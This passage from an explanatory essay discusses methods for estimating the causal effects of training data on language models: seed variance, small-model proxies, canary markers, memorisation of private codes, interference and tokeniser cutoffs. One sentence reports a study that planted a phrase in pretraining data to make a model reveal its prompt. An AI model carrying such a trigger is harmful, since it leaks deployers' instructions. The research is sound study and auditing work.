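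This objection is stronger for GSM8K than for MMLU. The multiple-choice questions used for fine-tuning came from other benchmarks and probably taught few of the facts that MMLU tests. More importantly, there was no significant gap in the cloze comparison, which involved no fine-tuning. GSM8K had no comparable check, so the large gap there could reflect real mathematical ability that newer models acquired in pretraining and older ones only in fine-tuning.

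Changing the pretraining data avoids the problem. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers selected web documents for their similarity to benchmark questions, and models trained on better-matched data improved. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions, so the method was not just finding copies of the test. The experiment confirms that pretraining on this kind of data raises scores, but it does not show how much of the difference between released models such data explains.

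For some purposes, adaptability is the right thing to measure. A company that plans to fine-tune a base model for legal work cares how well the model will perform after fine-tuning. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends giving models the same training before every benchmark comparison, partly because model rankings are then more consistent across benchmarks.

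### When the cause doesn't matter

Predicting a score often doesn't require knowing what caused it. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that overall scores were moderately predictable from compute across 11 architectures. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of multi-step tasks from the results of weaker models. If training on test-like data raises both the scores used for prediction and the score being predicted, the prediction may be no less accurate.

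The prediction can still fail if developers change their methods. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't account for leaked benchmark questions or differences within model families. If a developer trained heavily on the standard tests but not on the task of interest, the formula would predict too high a score for that task. A developer deciding whether to copy a rival's architecture also needs to know what the architecture itself contributes. Comparing released models cannot show this if the rival also used different data.

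## What experiments on training data assume in their turn

A researcher who changes the training data herself doesn't have to worry about why different developers chose different data. But training even one of the largest models is too expensive for almost everyone, so she usually runs a cheaper experiment and assumes the result applies to her original question. König and colleagues sort the ways this assumption can fail into four types adapted from the social sciences.

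In their notation, the effect of a change a to the training recipe is

E[y(a)] − E[y(∅)],

where y(a) and y(∅) are the outcomes with and without the change, and E is the average over the variation between runs. Suppose the researcher wants to know how much better a large model would answer questions about a minor painter if its developer added 100 documents about him to the pretraining corpus. Her experiment needs four kinds of validity:

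| Validity | What it requires | How she could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | The measured difference is close to the true average difference | She trains one model with the documents and one without, and the first does better by luck |
| Internal | The change caused the difference | The model with the documents also trains for more steps |
| External | The effect is the same for the recipe she cares about | She trains small models, which need more documents than the large one |
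| Construct | The change and the outcome are the ones in her question | She fine-tunes a finished model on the documents instead of adding them to pretraining |

### Repeating the same run

Comparing one altered run with one unaltered run assumes that repeating either would give nearly the same result. This is often reasonable for a model's overall loss (its average error in predicting the next token). *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 among five 300-million-parameter models with different starting weights and data orders. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) reports that repeat runs with the same random seed differed from the originals by at most 0.0029. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein trained 45 new versions of small Pythia models with different seeds and found that training was highly consistent apart from a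 few outlier runs.

Giving both models the same starting weights may not remove much of the noise. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the standard deviation was still 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Either source alone produced most of the variation, and changing the corpus might do the same. Some noise can remain even when everything is fixed. *Rewriting History* attributes the differences between its identical runs to the way training is spread across many processors.

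Scores on a particular ability can vary far more than loss. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe how they fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and built five new corpora to fix what looked like a problem with their data. Then they trained one configuration three times with different seeds. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

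2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

runs per condition, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With their σ of 4.4, that means 11 runs for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for one of 3.2. These numbers are rough, since three runs give a poor estimate of σ. The noise also depends on the outcome, because all three models reasoned in Greek equally consistently.

A published finding can be based on a single training run. An earlier study reported that training a model on strings of nested brackets before ordinary text reduced the number of tokens it needed to reach a given performance by 33%. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tested the idea again with three seeds in six languages. For their smallest models, they tested 48 combinations of natural language, bracket language and tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens). Bracket training helped in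 all three runs for 20 combinations, hurt in all three for 6, and had mixed results for 22.

If the brackets had no effect and each run were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, we would expect about six consistent gains and six consistent losses. The 20 consistent gains therefore suggest a real benefit in some combinations, including seven of the eight in English, while the six consistent losses could easily be due to chance. The combinations share some baseline runs, so they are not 48 independent tests. In the 22 mixed cases, a researcher who did only one run could have reported either a gain or a loss.

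### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Small models can predict a large model's loss very well. König and colleagues cite a developer that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But a small model can't show an effect that appears only in larger ones. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) added synthetic maths problems to the pretraining data of models of four sizes. Only models with at least 546 million parameters learned to solve such problems. Someone who tested only the smallest model, with 179 million parameters, might have concluded that the problems were useless as training data.

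The results of small experiments can also depend on settings unrelated to the question. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained 125-million-parameter models on a web corpus and on a version of it with more duplicates removed. The original corpus gave better results at one learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates gave better results at a slightly higher one. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's weights.

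They explain the reversal with a single training step. At learning rate η, the step changes the loss on test text by approximately −ηg + η²h/2, where g measures how well the training data push the weights in a direction that lowers that loss, and h measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. In an invented example, corpus A has g = 1 and h = 8, and corpus B has g = 0.8 and h = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0079. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.06 and B by 0.07, so B now looks better.

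Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training small models with a tiny learning rate, so that the g term dominates. Across 23 ways of preparing a corpus, this raised the rank correlation between the small model's ordering of the corpora and a tuned one-billion-parameter model's ordering to more than 0.95. But the method ranks corpora by overall loss. It doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how many examples of an event a model needs, because a tiny learning rate also changes how much the model learns from each example.

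### Fine-tuning as a stand-in for pretraining

To find out whether a model would reveal private text from its pretraining data, researchers often fine-tune a finished model on such text and try to extract it. König and colleagues argue that this tends to overstate the leakage. Fine-tuning usually goes through its data several times, while pretraining often goes through its data once, and the model may forget what it saw early in pretraining.

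In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on both dilution and forgetting. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of models with one and eight billion parameters. When the number of copies was the same, models trained on 500 billion tokens generally memorised less than models trained on 100 billion. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. A fine-tuning set dilutes each example much less. One example in a set of 10,000 is a ten-thousandth of the data, while a 100-token passage in a corpus of 100 billion tokens is a billionth.

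The outcome an experiment measures can also be a stand-in for what the model learned. Wei and colleagues found that inserting Wikipedia passages into the training data four times had a significant effect on one model's loss, but they detected no effect on its ability to reproduce the passages exactly until there were 16 copies. Both measurements are correct, but a researcher who tested only exact reproduction might wrongly conclude that four copies had no effect.

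### Removing more than the intended property

Changing the training data can have side effects, even in the right model and at the right stage. Kandpal and colleagues' deletions also shortened training, and setting the number of events in Snæbjarnarson and colleagues' automata also changed the length of the strings. *Rewriting History* warns that removing many documents also alters word frequencies and the mix of subjects. For example, deleting every page that mentions both Dante and Florence would remove a lot of text about medieval Italy. If the retrained model then did worse on Dante's birthplace, this could be partly because it had become worse at Italian names and places in general.

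Smaller edits reduce this problem. *Rewriting History* also describes an experiment on documents that mentioned professions for which a model showed a gender stereotype. The researchers swapped the pronouns in these documents, for instance from "he" to "she", and left the other words alone. After retraining, the model's accuracy differed less between sentences that fitted the stereotype and sentences that went against it. The edit still changed how often each pronoun occurred, and it could have produced odd documents in which "she" refers to someone named John. An even smaller edit might have had fewer side effects, but its effect on the model might have been too small to measure.

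### Marker texts as a built-in control group

A researcher can avoid training a second model by inserting a random selection of marker texts, often called canaries, into the training data. The markers left out serve as the control group. *Hubble* randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts so that the counts would be right. In an ordinary corpus, it's hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was simple or because it was repeated, but random assignment makes the number of copies unrelated to simplicity.

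Random assignment also lets researchers calculate what would happen if the model retained nothing. Suppose a researcher writes 100 markers, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data, and asks a colleague to guess the tosses by examining the trained model. If the model contains no trace of the markers, the colleague will get about 50 right, and the chance of getting at least 70 right is about one in 25,000.

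Such a test concerns the markers, which may behave differently from real private text. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to classify bank customers' queries. They added 64 markers, each of which linked an invented customer to a four-digit code. After training, they hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. A marker's exposure is

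log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank of the correct code),

so guessing gives about 1 and ranking the correct code first gives 13.29.

In every case, the model learned to write the code in its answer. If the training prompt also contained the code, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances, because the model had learned to copy the code instead of remembering it. If the prompt left the code out, median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances. A company that tested only markers whose prompts contained the code could wrongly conclude that its model would not reveal customers' codes.

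Timing mattered as well. These are the median exposures for markers that appeared eight times, with the code left out of the prompt:

| Learning rate | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

The number of appearances is the same throughout, but the results range from little better than guessing to perfect. Late markers had the strongest effect at a constant learning rate and the weakest when the rate fell, presumably because the last steps then barely changed the model. Wei and colleagues found that inserting texts late in pretraining increased memorisation, but this experiment suggests that such a finding may not hold under another learning-rate schedule.

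### Interference between training items

Using one model for both the inserted items and the control group saves a training run, but it assumes no interference between them. Banaei and colleagues' insertions, for example, also raised the probability of papers they had never inserted.

Schwarzschild and colleagues measured interference directly in a model that reads screenshots. They kept the codes, counts and training positions of one group of markers fixed, and replaced some ordinary examples with other markers that appeared 8 or 16 times each. For fixed markers that appeared once, median exposure rose from 4.11 to 6.99, so the correct code moved from about 1,160th to about 157th place among 20,000 candidates. For fixed markers that appeared twice, the correct code moved from about 20th place to first.

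The extra markers may have taught the model the general task of linking a screenshot to a code, which would make each code easier to learn. Whatever the reason, a researcher who wanted to know how many times a code must appear before the model memorises it would get different answers from the two runs. These experiments used fine-tuning, where markers make up a much larger share of the data than they would in pretraining, so the interference may be unusually strong.

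Wei and colleagues looked for interference in pretraining. Their inserted texts concerned copyright, privacy or leaked test questions. They trained three more models, each with only one of these groups, and the results matched those of the model trained with all three. This check can't detect interference within a group, but there are signs of it on WinoGrande, a test of choosing which word fits a blank in an ambiguous sentence. Models trained with some of the test's questions inserted did worse on the questions left out than models trained on the original corpus did. Comparing inserted questions with the ones left out would therefore overstate how much the insertion helped.

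Interference is a problem for estimating how strongly a model memorises a marker, but the coin-toss test can still show that the model retains some trace of the markers. If the model retained no information about which markers it was trained on, it couldn't help anyone guess them, however the markers affected one another.

### Ten experiments in one training run

Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments during a single pretraining run. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens, of which the experiments changed 1.8%. They also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Some experiments taught the model facts about invented people and things, while others leaked test questions into the training data or planted a phrase that made the model reveal its prompt.

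Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i when the run includes the set of experiments S. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if, for every experiment i and every set T of the others,

Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T).

In other words, an experiment's outcome doesn't depend on which other experiments share the run. With ten experiments, each could share a run with 511 different combinations of the others, far too many to test by pretraining. Instead, the researchers took a partly trained model and continued training it briefly on each experiment's data in turn, at about 1% of the text. After each short run, they measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They also did one short run with all the experiments' data included.

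To check that the method could detect interference, they applied it to benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant effect of one of their own experiments on another, but they excluded an experiment on verbatim completion because the method was unsuitable for it.

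Most of these comparisons would have missed the kind of interference that Schwarzschild and colleagues found, which appears only when a model is trained on both sets of markers. A model trained only on the additional markers has never seen the other markers' codes, so it can't recall them, and the comparison would show no effect. The short run with all ten experiments could reveal such interference, and its outcomes were similar to those of the separate runs. But that run used brief continued training in place of full pretraining, and interactions might take longer to develop.

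The full run reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies, including Liu and colleagues' finding that models can complete text they never saw verbatim. Since its results pointed in the same direction as the earlier ones, strong interference is unlikely, though weaker effects are possible. The main model scored 55.15% on 10,000 unrelated test questions, compared with 55.51% for a model trained without the experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour or when one changes a large part of the corpus.

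### Words on either side of a cutoff

Sometimes an arbitrary rule in the training process can serve as an experiment. Many tokenisers build their vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. They stop when the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose in advance. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model receives it as one token. Otherwise, the model might receive "he" and "llo".

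Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, asked how this affects the probability a model gives to a word. Comparing all the words in the vocabulary with those outside it would be misleading, because the first group is much more common. But the 31,990th and 32,010th pieces on the list should be very similar, and a cutoff at 32,000 puts only one of them in the vocabulary. The researchers therefore compared pieces close to the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. They fitted

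average log-probability = f(rank) + ψW,

where f is a straight line, W is 1 for pieces in the vocabulary and 0 for the rest, and ψ is the size of the jump at the cutoff.

In a model with 57 million parameters (not counting those that represent the tokens), the average log-probability at the cutoff was −7.72 with the piece in the vocabulary and −10.60 without it. The difference of 2.88 means that including a piece made its characters more than 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. Two words that occur nearly equally often can get very different probabilities because of the chosen vocabulary size.

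The method assumes continuity, meaning that without the cutoff, the average log-probability would change smoothly with rank at that point. This is plausible because the developer set the vocabulary size without regard to which words fell on either side. Like difference-in-differences and Elazar and colleagues' adjustment for measured confounders, the method doesn't assume that the groups it compares, here words inside and outside the vocabulary, are alike. The estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 pieces around the cutoff but stable with at least 1,000 on each side, and more flexible curves gave similar results.

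The estimate strictly applies only to pieces near the cutoff, though the nearly flat trend on both sides suggests that it may hold more widely. Interference is also possible here, because adding "hello" to the vocabulary makes "he" and "llo" appear less often as separate tokens in training, which could make the model worse at other words built from them.

### Observing large models and changing small ones

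The best argument for observational evidence at full scale is that it concerns the models people want to understand. An experiment on a 128,000-parameter transformer can firmly establish a cause but still provide little evidence about a model a million times larger. Some abilities don't exist at all at small scale. In Scivetti and colleagues' tests, only models with at least 400 million parameters did well on both the form and the meaning of "let alone". Observational studies can also use training runs that cost millions of dollars and that nobody will repeat, and they cover the full variety of natural text. If the aim is only to predict scores, as in Ruan and colleagues' work, observational studies may be enough.

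Scale, however, does not remove confounding, and released models are a selected group. König and colleagues cite evidence that some developers privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, which makes their methods look better than they are. A small experiment avoids both problems, and researchers can repeat it often enough to measure the noise. It can also settle some questions, as Misra and Mahowald's did for the construction in "a beautiful five days".

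König and colleagues recommend pursuing several strategies in parallel where possible, because the strategies tend to fail in different ways. Confounding could explain the correlation Kandpal and colleagues found between document counts and accuracy, and shorter training could explain part of the drop in accuracy after they deleted documents, but it would be a coincidence if two unrelated errors had supported the same conclusion.

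This argument is weaker when the studies share an assumption. Kandpal and colleagues found the relevant documents for both results by searching for the same pairs of names, so anything the search missed affected both. Combining strategies within a single study doesn't provide the same protection, because the study then depends on the assumptions of every strategy, as it did when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared fine-tuned released models.
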